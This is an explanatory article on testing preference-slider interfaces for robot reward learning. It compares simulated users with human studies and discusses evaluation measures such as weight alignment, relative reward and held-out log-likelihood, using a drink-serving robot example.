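# Testing slider interfaces for robot preference learning with real people and with simulated users

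## What does a preference slider ask of people, and who are the simulated users?

Preference learning is a way for robots to learn how a person wants a task done. The robot shows the person possible motions, and its software infers from the person's judgements what to aim for. The method suits tasks that have no single correct motion. For example, a robot arm may have to serve a drink past a hot pan. Customers may want orange juice, water or milk, and they may differ on how fast the arm should move and whether it should carry the glass over the pan or behind it.

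A customer could take the controls and demonstrate the motion, but Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions* that demonstrations are hard to give when a robot has many joints. Watching two finished motions and picking the better one is much easier. With a preference slider, the customer also shows how much she prefers that motion by how far she drags a marker towards it along a bar. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) proposed this use of a slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* and built the drink-serving task to test it on Fetch, a wheeled one-armed robot.

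### From an answer to an estimate

A trajectory is one complete motion of the robot. Wilde and colleagues prepared 120 trajectories for the serving task and described each by eight features, which are measured properties of the motion. Speed and maximum height each take one of four values between 0 and 1. The other six are either 0 or 1: one for each of the three drinks, one for the direction the pan points, one for whether the glass travels behind or over the pan, and one for whether the robot hits the pan.

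A reward function turns these features into a single number for how good the trajectory is. Here it computes a weighted sum, multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. The weights express what the customer cares about. As an invented example, suppose her weights are 0.5 for orange juice, 0.4 for water, 0.3 for speed, −0.6 for carrying the glass over the pan, and zero for every other feature. Trajectory A brings orange juice behind the pan at a speed of 0.33 and scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Trajectory B brings water over the pan at full speed and scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.1, so she should prefer A by 0.5.

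*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) gives the usual reason for using features: learning a reward directly from every position and movement of the robot is intractable, while a short list of features lets the robot learn from far fewer interactions. But the features also limit which preferences the robot can learn. If the customer dislikes jerky motion and no feature measures jerkiness, no set of weights can express that dislike. A plain weighted sum of these eight features also can't express a conditional preference such as "go fast, but only when you are behind the pan".

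The customer's weights are unknown at first, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over all the weights she might have. It shows her a pair of trajectories, called a query. After she answers, the software raises the probability of weights that make her answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It does this with Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a set of weights proportional to its old probability times the probability that a customer with those weights would give this answer. The robot then picks the next pair, and the process repeats. After the last query, the robot takes the average of the distribution as its estimate of the weights and performs the trajectory that scores highest under that estimate.

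Suppose the robot considers only two customers, who are equally likely. One is the cautious customer above, who fears for her drink, and the other has the same tastes but does not mind the pan. For the second customer, A still earns 0.6, but B earns 0.7. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard formula for noisy choices, in which the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The cautious customer chooses A with probability 0.62, and the other chooses it with probability 0.475. If the answer is "A", the probability that the robot faces the cautious customer rises from 50% to 57%. Someone has to watch two videos for this modest gain, which is why researchers look for richer answers and better questions.

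Updating a distribution over weights by Bayes' rule is still one of two common approaches to learning preferences from rankings, according to *Improving through Interaction* (2026).

### Strict choice, soft choice and scale feedback

A strict choice allows two answers, "A" or "B". If the customer never made mistakes, the answer "A" would eliminate every set of weights under which B scores higher. But it would not show whether the customer finds A only slightly better or would reject B altogether.

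Soft choice adds a third answer, "about equal". This helps when the two trajectories are close, because a customer who has to pick one may pick almost at random. If she says "about equal", the robot learns that the two rewards are similar.

Scale feedback is a number from −1 to 1 that the customer gives by moving a slider bar. A value of 1 means a strong preference for one trajectory, −1 a strong preference for the other, and 0 no preference. In their studies with participants, Wilde and colleagues set the bar to move in steps of 0.1, which gives 21 positions. Soft choice amounts to a slider with positions only at −1, 0 and 1, and the paper treats it that way in its simulations.

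The benefit is clearest when a customer makes no errors and moves the marker in proportion to the difference in reward. A position partway along the bar then determines both the size and the direction of that difference. Wilde and colleagues prove, for this error-free case only, that the weights still possible after slider answers are always a subset of those still possible after choices on the same queries.

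The difference can be measured in bits. In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. According to Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit, and sorting a trajectory into one of n ordered categories gives at most log2(n) bits. By the same arithmetic, a slider with n positions gives at most log2(n) bits.

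| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict choice | 2 | 1 bit |
| Soft choice | 3 | log2(3), about 1.6 bits |
| Slider in steps of 0.1 | 21 | log2(21), about 4.4 bits |

Real answers provide less information than these maximums. To get 4.4 bits from a slider, the robot would have to consider all 21 positions equally likely before the answer, and the customer's weights would have to determine her position exactly. If a customer with fixed weights might instead put the marker on any of five neighbouring positions, depending on her mood and how precisely she moves the marker, the information falls by log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, to roughly 2.1. Inconsistency also reduces the information from choices. For the two customers above, the answer to the query provides only about 0.016 bits on average, because both choose so erratically. If every reward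 were ten times as large, their choices would be much more consistent, and the same query would provide about half a bit.

So the slider's advantage depends on people using it consistently, and that is harder than the table suggests. A choice only requires people to pick the trajectory they prefer, but with a slider they must also show how strongly they prefer it, on a bar with no unit for strength. On her first query, the customer has seen only two of the 120 trajectories, yet she must decide how far from the middle to set the slider without knowing how strong her later preferences will be.

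### Picking the next pair

A set of 120 trajectories has 7,140 possible pairs. No one will watch more than a small fraction of them, so it matters which pairs the robot shows.

Random querying draws pairs by chance. It needs no calculation and isn't biased towards any part of the problem, but it wastes questions. The robot may ask about orange juice against milk long after the customer's taste in drinks is clear.

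In information-gain querying, the robot computes how much the customer's answer to each candidate pair should reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and shows the pair with the largest expected reduction. Bıyık and colleagues show that this expected reduction equals the robot's uncertainty about what the customer will answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain in her answer even if the robot knew her weights. A good question is therefore one that the customer can answer easily but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

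A robot will ask odd questions if it ignores whether the customer can answer them. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast she wants it to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If it only tries to halve the range, it will ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and she will not see the difference. They also prove that volume removal, a popular older method of choosing questions to rule out as many weights as possible, gives its highest score to a pair of identical trajectories. In their user study, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal ones on all three tasks.

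Planning the best whole sequence of questions would take too much computation, so the robot plans only one question ahead. Wilde and colleagues also test another rule, max regret, which shows two trajectories that are each ideal for a different plausible customer, chosen so that mistaking one customer for the other would reduce performance the most. Bıyık, who helped develop the information-gain method, writes in a later overview, *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, that the method is still widely used.

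The robot uses a formula for how people answer to judge whether a question is easy. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that if the formula describes the customer badly, the robot will choose questions that would be easy for somebody else.

### Sliders that do a different job

Roboticists use sliders for several purposes, and results from one may not apply to another. The customer in the drink example could have a slider that sets the arm's speed directly. *Interactive Tuning of Robot Program Parameters via Expected Divergence Maximization* (Racca, Kyrki and Cakmak, 2020) tested sliders of this kind. People set a value such as speed or gripping force, ran the motion, watched it and adjusted the value again. They had to search for good values themselves and know which setting to change. Eight novices took about 13 minutes to tune a hand-over task with these sliders, and about 8 minutes when the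 robot proposed values and they pressed a button for "higher", "lower" or "fine". This very small study compared adjusting settings with answering questions, so it is not evidence about whether a slider works better than a choice between two trajectories.

In reward sketching, a person scores progress over time within a single video. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to draw a curve between 0 and 1 while moving back and forth through a recording. The curve rose as the robot came closer to its goal. For the drink task, it would show how near the glass was to being served at each moment. Cabi and colleagues say the technique fits poorly where variable speed matters, and our customer cares about speed.

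A slider can also grade a single action. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), a trainee sees the robot at one moment and the action it takes, then drags a red bar to assign a reward. During training, a blue bar shows the ideal answer. A slider can't show a customer the ideal answer for her own drink preference, because no one else knows the right position. From here on, "slider" means the kind that compares two trajectories, unless noted otherwise.

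### People and programs that stand in for them

Researchers test these interfaces with real people or with simulated users. In a user study, they recruit people, show them queries, record their answers and usually ask for their opinions of the interface and the robot's final behaviour. A simulated user is a program that answers in a person's place. The researcher gives the program a set of weights, often drawn at random. For each query, the program computes the reward of both trajectories, uses a formula to convert the difference into a choice or a slider position, and usually adds some random error. The learning software has no access to the weights, but the researcher knows them and can compare them with what the robot learned.

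Bıyık and colleagues tested their methods with both simulated users and real people. The simulated users had 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, and because these weights were known, the researchers could count how often each method of querying led to a wrong answer. The real participants' weights were unknown, so the researchers asked them how easy each question was. There were 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for the Fetch robot. In the two simulated tasks, participants also said which of two final trajectories better fitted their preferences. Information gain did better than volume removal with both simulated users and people. This is encouraging for using simulated users to guide the choice of queries, though the participants gave strict choices and did not use a slider.

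Simulated users are cheap, don't get tired and can answer thousands of queries overnight, but they can't see a display or move a slider by hand. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) studies whether people compare robot motions differently in a virtual-reality headset and on a flat screen. This requires human participants, because a program that receives only the features of each motion would give the same answers in both cases.

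Some of the slider's expected benefits are mathematical, and a program can test those well. The rest depend on what a person means when she leaves the marker two-thirds of the way along the bar. Wilde and colleagues tested the slider on simulated users and then on 32 participants. In the simulations, the program placed the marker using the same rule that the robot used to interpret it. Real users don't know that rule, so a slider that helps simulated users teach the robot may not help real people.

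## How does a simulated slider user work, and what can it not show?

A simulated slider user is a short calculation that turns a set of weights into a position on the bar. Each step of the calculation is an assumption about how people use sliders.

### From a reward difference to a slider position

In the model of Wilde and colleagues, the program starts from the difference in reward between the two trajectories, which is 0.5 for the cautious customer in the drink example. Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on how much the rewards of two trajectories can differ for her. The program therefore searches all pairs in the robot's collection for the largest difference, called the maximum reward gap, δ. Her ideal trajectory brings orange juice behind the pan at full speed and scores 0.8. The worst brings milk over the pan at the lowest speed and scores −0.6. If the collection contains both, δ is 1.4.

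Some people push a slider to its end for a moderate preference, and others save the ends for extreme cases. The model allows for this with a saturation value α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The user pushes the marker all the way once the difference reaches α × δ. Below that point, the marker moves in proportion to the difference:

position = (reward of A − reward of B) / (α × δ)

Results above 1 count as 1, and results below −1 count as −1. Suppose, to use rounder numbers, that δ is 10 and A beats B by 3.

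| Saturation α | Difference at which the slider reaches its end | Position for a difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |

These three users have identical tastes but give three different answers. The user with α = 0.25 has also reached the end of the slider. If the next pair differed by 6, she would answer 1 again, and the robot could not detect that her second preference was twice as strong.

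The robot estimates the weights and α together because both are unknown. It can calculate δ from any candidate weights, then use a candidate α to predict where the marker should have landed. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect this prediction, because doubling every weight doubles both the reward difference and δ. Two customers with the same priorities would therefore give identical answers, even if one cared intensely about everything and the other hardly cared at all.

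The program then adds a random error from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, and rounds the result to the nearest position that the slider allows. With σ = 0.1 and steps of 0.1, a simulated user whose error-free answer is 0.6 answers 0.6 about 38% of the time, 0.5 and 0.7 about 24% of the time each, and a position further away the remaining 13% of the time.

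The program caps the position at 1 before it adds the error, so a simulated user with an overwhelming preference is as likely to miss the end of the bar as one whose preference only just reaches it. With the settings above, both would stop at 0.9 or lower about 31% of the time. This looks doubtful as a description of people, because a person who loves one trajectory and hates the other would probably just push the marker until it stops.

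For soft choice, the program rounds to −1, 0 or 1, so everything between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0. In the example, the user with α = 1 would almost always answer "about equal", even though A beats B by 3 out of a possible 10. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that this rounding changes when users give the neutral answer, but they consider the comparison fair because their version of soft choice learned more than the one Bıyık and colleagues tested earlier on a similar driving task.

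### Scoring what the robot learned

Because the researchers set the true weights themselves, they can score the robot's estimate directly. Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights:

alignment = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ × ‖w‖)

Here w stands for the true weights and ŵ for the estimate. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An alignment of 1 means the robot has all the proportions right, and a random guess scores about 0 on average. Alignment doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, which is sensible when that size can't be learned from the slider.

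Relative reward concerns the robot's behaviour:

relative reward = (true reward of the trajectory that is best under ŵ) / (true reward of the trajectory that is best under w)

Suppose the robot learns the customer's taste in drinks exactly but underestimates how much she cares about speed (0.1 instead of 0.3) and about the pan (−0.2 instead of −0.6). The alignment is 0.89, but the robot will still bring orange juice behind the pan at full speed, so the relative reward is 1. Both formulas contain the true weights, so nobody can compute either for a real customer, and each has weaknesses even in simulation.

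### The driving simulation

Wilde and colleagues ran their main simulation on a driving task, in which a robot car shares a three-lane road with another car. They added six features to the four used in earlier papers to make the learning problem harder. The ten features describe how well the car keeps to a lane, its speed, its heading, its average and smallest distance from the other car, the smoothness of the ride, the distance covered, and whether the car ends up in the left, middle or right lane.

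The simulations combined each of 71 random sets of weights with saturation values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for 284 runs per method. The noise level was 0.1. In each run, the robot asked 20 queries, drawing its pairs from 200 trajectories, each of which was the best for some random set of weights. The baseline was soft choice because strict choice did slightly worse.

The slider led to higher alignment under all three ways of picking queries, but the main text and the appendix give different exact values.

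| How the robot picked queries | Soft choice and slider, main text | Soft choice and slider, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | .77 and .86 | .79 and .90 |
| Max regret | .67 and .76 | .67 and .75 |
| Random | .64 and .75 | .63 and .77 |

Wilde and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It may arise because the additional simulations in their appendix used 160 runs per method instead of 284, but they do not say that this table comes from those runs. Either way, the slider improves alignment under information gain, by .09 according to the text and .11 according to the appendix. The runs are not fully independent, because each set of weights appears four times, but the increase is still several times its standard error if one counts only the distinct sets.

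According to the appendix, the slider with information gain reached an alignment of .81 after ten queries, slightly more than soft choice reached after twenty. The slider at ten queries was also ahead of soft choice at twenty with max regret (.71 against .67) and with random queries (.67 against .63). So in this simulation, one slider answer was about as useful as two soft choices. Choosing good queries mattered about as much as using the slider, since soft choice with information gain ended at .79 and the slider with random queries ended at .77.

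Relative reward improved much less. According to the main text, it rose from .97 to 1 for both information gain and max regret, and from .94 to .97 for random queries. The slider helped the robot estimate the user's weights more accurately, but soft choice had already taught it to drive almost as well as it could, so there was little room to improve the final trajectory.

The size of the slider's advantage also depends on settings that the researchers chose. The gap between the slider and soft choice was smaller with the original four features. When Wilde and colleagues raised the noise level to 0.3, every method learned less. The slider kept its lead in alignment and relative reward, but the two interfaces were almost equal in held-out log-likelihood, which measures how well the robot predicts answers it did not learn from. The main simulation used a noise level of 0.1, but a level of 0.35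 best fitted the answers of real people in a small pilot.

### A proof for users who make no errors

Simulations cover only the cases that someone runs. Wilde and colleagues showed that, for error-free users with any weights, slider answers rule out everything that choices rule out. For the same queries, the worst-case error is therefore never larger with slider answers than with strict choices. The worst-case error is the error of the worst estimate that the robot could pick from the weights still possible, measured as 1 minus the alignment or 1 minus the relative reward.

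Suppose the user prefers A to B on a query. For a given set of candidate weights, let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let δ now be the maximum reward gap under those weights.

- If the user chooses "A", the weights remain possible when d is at least 0.
- If she pushes the slider to 1, they remain possible when d is at least α × δ. This product can't be negative, so d is again at least 0.
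- If she stops at a position p between 0 and 1, they remain possible only when d equals p × α × δ. This can't be negative either.

Any weights consistent with the slider answer are therefore also consistent with the choice. This is true for each query, so it is true for all the queries together. The worst estimate consistent with the slider answers therefore can't be worse than the worst estimate consistent with the choices.

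This works even if the robot doesn't know α, because α × δ is never negative. But the answers have to be exact. Suppose the user's correct position is 0.6 and she leaves the marker at 0.7. A robot that knows her α and takes the answer literally will rule out her true weights. If she had answered "A", the robot would have kept them.

The argument fails even if the only error is rounding. On a slider with steps of 0.1, an answer of 0 means only that the difference is at most 5% of α × δ in either direction. That answer doesn't show which trajectory the user prefers, whereas a strict choice would have. The proof is a good reason to expect more from a slider than from a choice when errors are small, but it doesn't establish how small they have to be.

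### Simulated users with other faults

The simulated drivers' only error is placing the marker slightly off. Real people also click on the wrong video, or judge a clip by its last few seconds. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces simulated users, called teachers, with a wider range of faults. They are meant for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a simulated robot, practises a task by trial and error and receives comparisons between short clips of its behaviour. The teachers choose between clips and do not use a slider.

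The starting point is a perfect teacher, or oracle, which always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues then change one thing at a time:

- The random teacher prefers clip A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−βd), where d is the difference in reward. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches the oracle. Lee and colleagues set β to 1, which gives the formula for noisy choices that Bıyık and colleagues use.
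- The short-sighted teacher gives each moment in a clip 0.9 times the importance of the moment after it. Something that happens 20 steps before the end counts for only 12% as much as the final step.
- The mistaken teacher reverses 10% of its answers.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward.
- The "equal" teacher calls the clips equally good if their rewards differ by less than a threshold.

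The random and mistaken teachers both give wrong answers, but the random teacher does so mainly when the two clips are close in value. If one clip is better by 5, the random teacher picks the worse one less than 1% of the time, while the mistaken teacher still does so 10% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms with these teachers on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the "equal" teacher, none of which ever labels the worse clip as better. They often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. On the four-legged walking task, skipped queries and "equal" answers were even more useful than the oracle's perfect choices. A study with participants could not separate these effects so cleanly, because researchers can't make a person answer wrongly exactly 10% of the time and perfectly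 otherwise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each teacher on its own may not match how real people behave.

Researchers have kept using these teachers. *RIME* (2024), which is about learning from unreliable answers, uses the oracle, "equal" and mistaken teachers. Its threshold for "equal" rises with the robot's average score, so the same difference in score between two attempts can produce a preference early in training but a tie once the robot is skilled.

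More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, aimed to serve many users with only a few trained behaviours. Their 30 users are all programs. Each has three weights and labels single clips as good or bad. To make the labels more human, Kim and colleagues pick one of the five B-Pref faults at random for each label. They use two fault strengths, which change 16% and 28% of the labels. They present no measurements of people to support these rates.

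Kim and colleagues also changed the faults. In B-Pref, the skipping teacher skips only when both clips are poor, but they delete labels at random. They leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

Researchers could easily give a simulated slider user the same faults, and doing so would reveal a weakness of the Gaussian model. If a user confuses the two videos, her answer of 0.6 becomes −0.6. At a noise level of 0.1, this is an error of 12 standard deviations, so the robot would treat her true weights as almost impossible after one such mistake. The driving simulation does not show this problem because its simulated users never make that kind of mistake.

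### The same formula on both sides

The driving simulation is circular because Wilde and colleagues derived the robot's method of interpreting answers from the model that generates them. The simulated user and the robot both use a weighted sum of the same ten features, a slider marker that moves in proportion to the reward difference up to a saturation point, and Gaussian error. The robot has to estimate the weights and α, but it starts with the correct formula. Information-gain querying uses the same formula, so it has the same advantage.

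The simulation therefore shows that a robot learns more from a slider than from soft choices if it already has the right formula for how its user turns preferences into slider positions. This result is informative because the gain could have been negligible, or the approximations the robot makes to pick queries could have spoiled it. Having the right formula doesn't guarantee success. The algorithms in B-Pref assume the same kind of choice formula that the random teacher follows, yet they often learned poorly from that teacher. However, the simulation can't show whether the slider formula describes how people behave.

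A customer might be perfectly consistent but move the marker to the square root of the fraction that the formula prescribes. With α = 1 and δ = 10, she answers a difference of 3 with 0.55 and a difference of 6 with 0.77. The robot estimates that her second preference is 1.4 times as strong as her first, although it is actually twice as strong. Changing α doesn't help, because it scales both answers equally. More queries of this kind wouldn't help either, because she would distort every answer in the same way.

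Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that users may care about features that the robot doesn't have, may not follow a weighted sum, or may be unsure of some answers. They intend the random error to cover all of these cases. It represents uncertainty reasonably well but a missing feature poorly, because the program draws a new error for every query and these errors tend to cancel out. If the customer dislikes jerky motion, she will move the marker away from the jerkier trajectory every time. If the robot has no feature for jerkiness and fast trajectories also tend to be jerky, it may conclude that she dislikes speed.

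The simulated user also has information that no participant could have. Before it answers the first query, the program compares all 19,900 pairs among the 200 trajectories to find δ, so it can place every answer on a scale that runs up to the largest difference between any two trajectories. A person who answers 20 queries sees at most 40 of the trajectories.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by generating answers with one formula and interpreting them with another. B-Pref does this in part, because it simulates short-sighted and mistaken teachers but its algorithms make no special allowance for them. Researchers could do the same with the square-root customer, or with a customer whose α changes halfway through. These simulations would show how much harm a particular departure from the assumed formula does. Researchers still have to record what people do to find out which departures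 are common and how large they are.

### What simulation is good for, and where people come in

Simulation is still useful. It gives researchers the correct weights to check against and lets them run comparisons on a large scale. Testing two forms of answer with three ways of picking queries, with 284 runs of 20 queries for each combination, produces 34,080 answers. The same simulated user can face all six combinations and start afresh each time, whereas a person would bring experience from the first 20 queries to the next 20.

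Simulation is especially useful for discarding bad methods. If a robot can't learn from a simulated user who follows the robot's assumptions, it is unlikely to do better with a person who doesn't, so there is little reason to test the method with participants. Good results in simulation are much weaker evidence than bad ones, because the method may depend on the match between the formula that simulates the user and the one the robot uses to interpret the user's answers.

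Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, take a similar view of choices between clips. They note that most research in this area relies on simulated users, usually perfect ones. After comparing simulated users' answers with those of a crowd of people, they support using simulated users to develop methods and test which parts matter, but warn that conclusions about how well the trained robot performs do not carry over directly to people.

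Even a formula that predicts people's answers well also leaves out parts of the task. A simulated user that runs on a formula doesn't have to watch two videos, remember the first while watching the second, or work out which end of the bar belongs to which video. Wilde and colleagues gave their participants a two-question quiz to check that they understood the interface, which this kind of simulated user doesn't need. Language models that play the part of a user are a separate case.

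The driving simulation compares the two interfaces after equal numbers of answers, so it doesn't account for the effort each answer takes. If ten slider answers are worth about twenty soft choices, the slider saves a customer time only if one slider answer takes her less than about twice as long as one choice. Researchers have to time real people to find out how long answers take, and ask them what they think of the interface. Before their user studies, Wilde and colleagues predicted that participants would rate the slider as easy to use and as expressive as soft choice, but the driving simulation could not test either prediction.

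## What can a study measure when a person's true preference is unknown?

A customer who has just answered 20 queries may know that she wants orange juice and worries about the pan, but she can't say that speed has a weight of 0.3 and the pan −0.6. Without her true weights, researchers can't compute weight alignment or relative reward, so they have to measure something else or give her a preference to follow.

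The loss is smaller than it seems, because both scores can mislead even in simulation.

### Why the simulation scores can mislead

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows this with a robot that drives to a goal at constant speed and chooses how tightly to turn. Each path has two features, its length and its jerk, which measures how abruptly the motion changes. Both count against a path, so all rewards are negative. The simulated user gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Estimate A gives length a weight of 0.4 and jerk a weight of 0.6, and estimate B does the reverse.

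| Weights the robot uses | Alignment | Reward, first goal | Relative reward, first goal | Reward, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 1 | −5.84 | 1 | −3.39 |
| Estimate A | .98 | −5.92 | .98 | −3.56 |
| Estimate B | .98 | −6.36 | .92 | −3.39 |

(For negative rewards they turn the ratio upside down, so that 1 is still the best relative reward.)

The two estimates have the same alignment, but they lead to paths of different quality. For the first goal, B's path gives the user 0.52 less reward than the path the user's own weights would produce, while A's gives 0.08 less. For the second goal, B's path is as good as the one from the user's own weights, and A's gives 0.17 less reward. Testing on the first goal alone would therefore favor A, the worse estimate for the second goal.

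The robot performs whichever trajectory scores highest under its weights. That trajectory can stay the same over a wide range of weights and then change abruptly. For example, a robot that has to get past an obstacle may take the same detour under many different weights, and switch to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough. Two estimates of the weights on either side of that switching point can be almost identical and still send the robot along different routes.

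Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the robot may lose any amount of reward however close the alignment is to 1, unless it equals 1. They also prove that a high relative reward in one task guarantees nothing better than 0 in another. These are worst cases, so they also ran simulations on three robot tasks, including serving drinks with the trajectories from the slider study. They drew 100 random sets of weights, used some as the true preferences of simulated users, and treated all 100 as possible estimates. Then they calculated Pearson correlations, where 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means no such relationship.

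| Task | Features | Alignment with relative reward | Relative reward in training with relative reward in a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a small robot among people | 3 | .41 | .44 |
| Driving a car on a road | 4 | .45 | .48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | .45 | .80 |

These are means, and individual results vary widely. The correlation between alignment and relative reward for a single user and task ranged from −.39 to .96. For one user, estimates with an alignment of about .95 gave a normalised relative reward below .25, while for others, nearly every estimate with an alignment above .5 was close to optimal.

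These simulations used random draws instead of a learning algorithm, which would usually produce estimates closer to the truth, so the correlations in a real experiment may differ. Even so, the slider's higher alignment in the driving simulation is weak evidence by itself that the car would drive better. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing the learned weights in several new situations, as is common in machine learning. This helps with relative reward but still requires the true weights.

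### Predicting answers kept out of learning

Researchers can test a learned model on a real customer by asking her extra queries and keeping her answers out of learning. Prediction accuracy is the share of these held-out queries on which she chose the trajectory that the model rated higher. Held-out log-likelihood also accounts for the model's confidence. It is the average, over the held-out queries, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her actual answer. The best possible score is 0, and a model that gives each of two trajectories a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69.

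Suppose two models predict a participant's three held-out choices. The first gives her actual answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45. Both models have an accuracy of two out of three. The first has an average log-likelihood of −0.74, which is worse than the −0.69 from tossing a coin, because it gave her third answer a probability of only 0.2. The second model's average is −0.61.

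Neither measure has a fixed standard for a good result, because people are not fully predictable. The cautious customer from the first section chooses A over B with probability 0.62. On queries like that one, even a robot that knew her weights exactly would predict only 62% of her choices correctly and reach a log-likelihood of −0.66, only slightly better than the coin. A poor score may therefore mean that the robot learned little or that she answers erratically.

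Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that these measures are indirect and depend on which queries the researchers hold out. If the robot has 40 trajectories for each of the three drinks, about two-thirds of random pairs will involve different drinks. A model that has learned only that the customer wants orange juice will then score quite well, even if it has learned nothing about the pan. Testing it on pairs of orange juice trajectories that the customer would rate almost equally would reveal that gap.

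A study can also fail to detect that the robot's model is missing a feature. If a customer dislikes jerky motion but the robot learns that the customer dislikes speed, it will still predict well, because fast trajectories tend to be jerky in the held-out pairs too. Its predictions will fail only on pairs where a fast trajectory is smooth or a slow one is jerky.

To compare a model trained on slider answers with one trained on choices, researchers must have both predict the same kind of answer. Random guessing among 21 slider positions gives a log-likelihood of −3.04, so a score of −2 would be respectable for slider answers but terrible for strict choices. If the held-out answers are slider positions, the model trained on choices has no data on how readily the customer pushes the marker to the end. If they are choices, the model trained on slider answers needs an extra assumption to turn its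 predicted positions into choices. For a fair comparison, researchers should probably hold out answers of both kinds.

### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can find out how predictable a person is by repeating some queries later in the session. If she chooses option A with probability p each time, and her first answer doesn't influence her second, she will agree with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 that is 82%. At p = 0.62 it is 53%, barely more than chance. Conversely, if a group of people agree with themselves on 82% of repeated queries, and all the queries are about equally hard, no model can be expected to predict more than about 90% of their choices.

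Asking people the same slider query twice can help show whether prediction errors come from people answering inconsistently or from a formula that misdescribes how they answer, two problems that look the same in other data. In the pilot for the slider study, a noise level of 0.35 best fitted people's answers. If all of that noise came from people putting the marker in a different place each time, the difference between a person's two answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.49 (√2 × 0.35, ignoring the ends of the bar), which is a quarter of the bar's length. If people instead returned to within 0.1 of their first answer, most of the error would have to come from the formula, and adding more random noise to the simulated user would be the wrong correction.

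Repeating a query shows whether a participant answers consistently, but consistent answers can still misstate her preference. A participant who always favours the video on the left will give the same answer each time unless the researchers swap the sides. She may also repeat an answer because she remembers it, or change it because seeing better trajectories has changed her preference. Each repeated query also takes time that could have gone to a new one.

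### Opinions of the result and of the process

None of these measures shows whether the customer likes what the robot finally does. To find out, researchers can show her the trajectory the robot has learned to choose and ask her to rate it. Her rating is the closest substitute for relative reward, and unlike alignment it concerns the robot's behaviour. But relative reward compares that trajectory with the best one available, which the customer has probably never seen, so she may give a high rating to a merely decent trajectory. Ratings may also be too close to separate two methods that both learn well. A direct comparison of the two final trajectories, which Bıyık and colleagues used in their study of easy questions, should detect smaller differences, but it shows only which trajectory is better, not whether either is good.

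Researchers also commonly ask participants about the process, using a seven- or nine-point scale to rate their agreement that the queries were easy to answer or that the interface let them express what they wanted. The exact wording matters. On the two-item "expression" scale in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), for example, participants rate whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether any were wasted. These items are sensible for evaluating how the robot picks pairs, but they wouldn't show whether a slider lets people express more than a choice does, because the same pairs could appear with either interface.

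Many studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. Averaging the scales can hide what changed. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered pairwise queries with 12 people from an earlier study who had guided a robot arm by hand. The average workload was 17.4 out of 100 for queries and 24.2 for guiding the arm. Much of the gap came from physical demand, which was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Without it, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. Moving a slider and clicking a button both take almost no physical effort. If the slider raised mental demand by 12 points and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 2, so a study of sliders should report mental demand separately.

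Perceived adaptation is how much people feel that the robot changes in response to their answers. In *Improving through Interaction*, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to gesture. They followed their own preferences, ranking three trajectories in each query. The robot picked the trajectories by information gain, by an evolutionary search called CMA-ES that moves towards whatever people rank highly, or by CMA-ES-IG, which adds a step that keeps the trajectories easy to tell apart. Participants rated perceived adaptation and ease of use, then put the three methods in order in a forced ranking.

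| Method | Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Mean rank (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Information gain came last in the ranking, but it had the highest alignment and the lowest regret in all four of the paper's simulated robot tasks. Regret is the reward lost by performing the learned trajectory instead of the best one. The differences were mostly small. On a driving task, for example, information gain's alignment was .95, against .93 for the other two methods.

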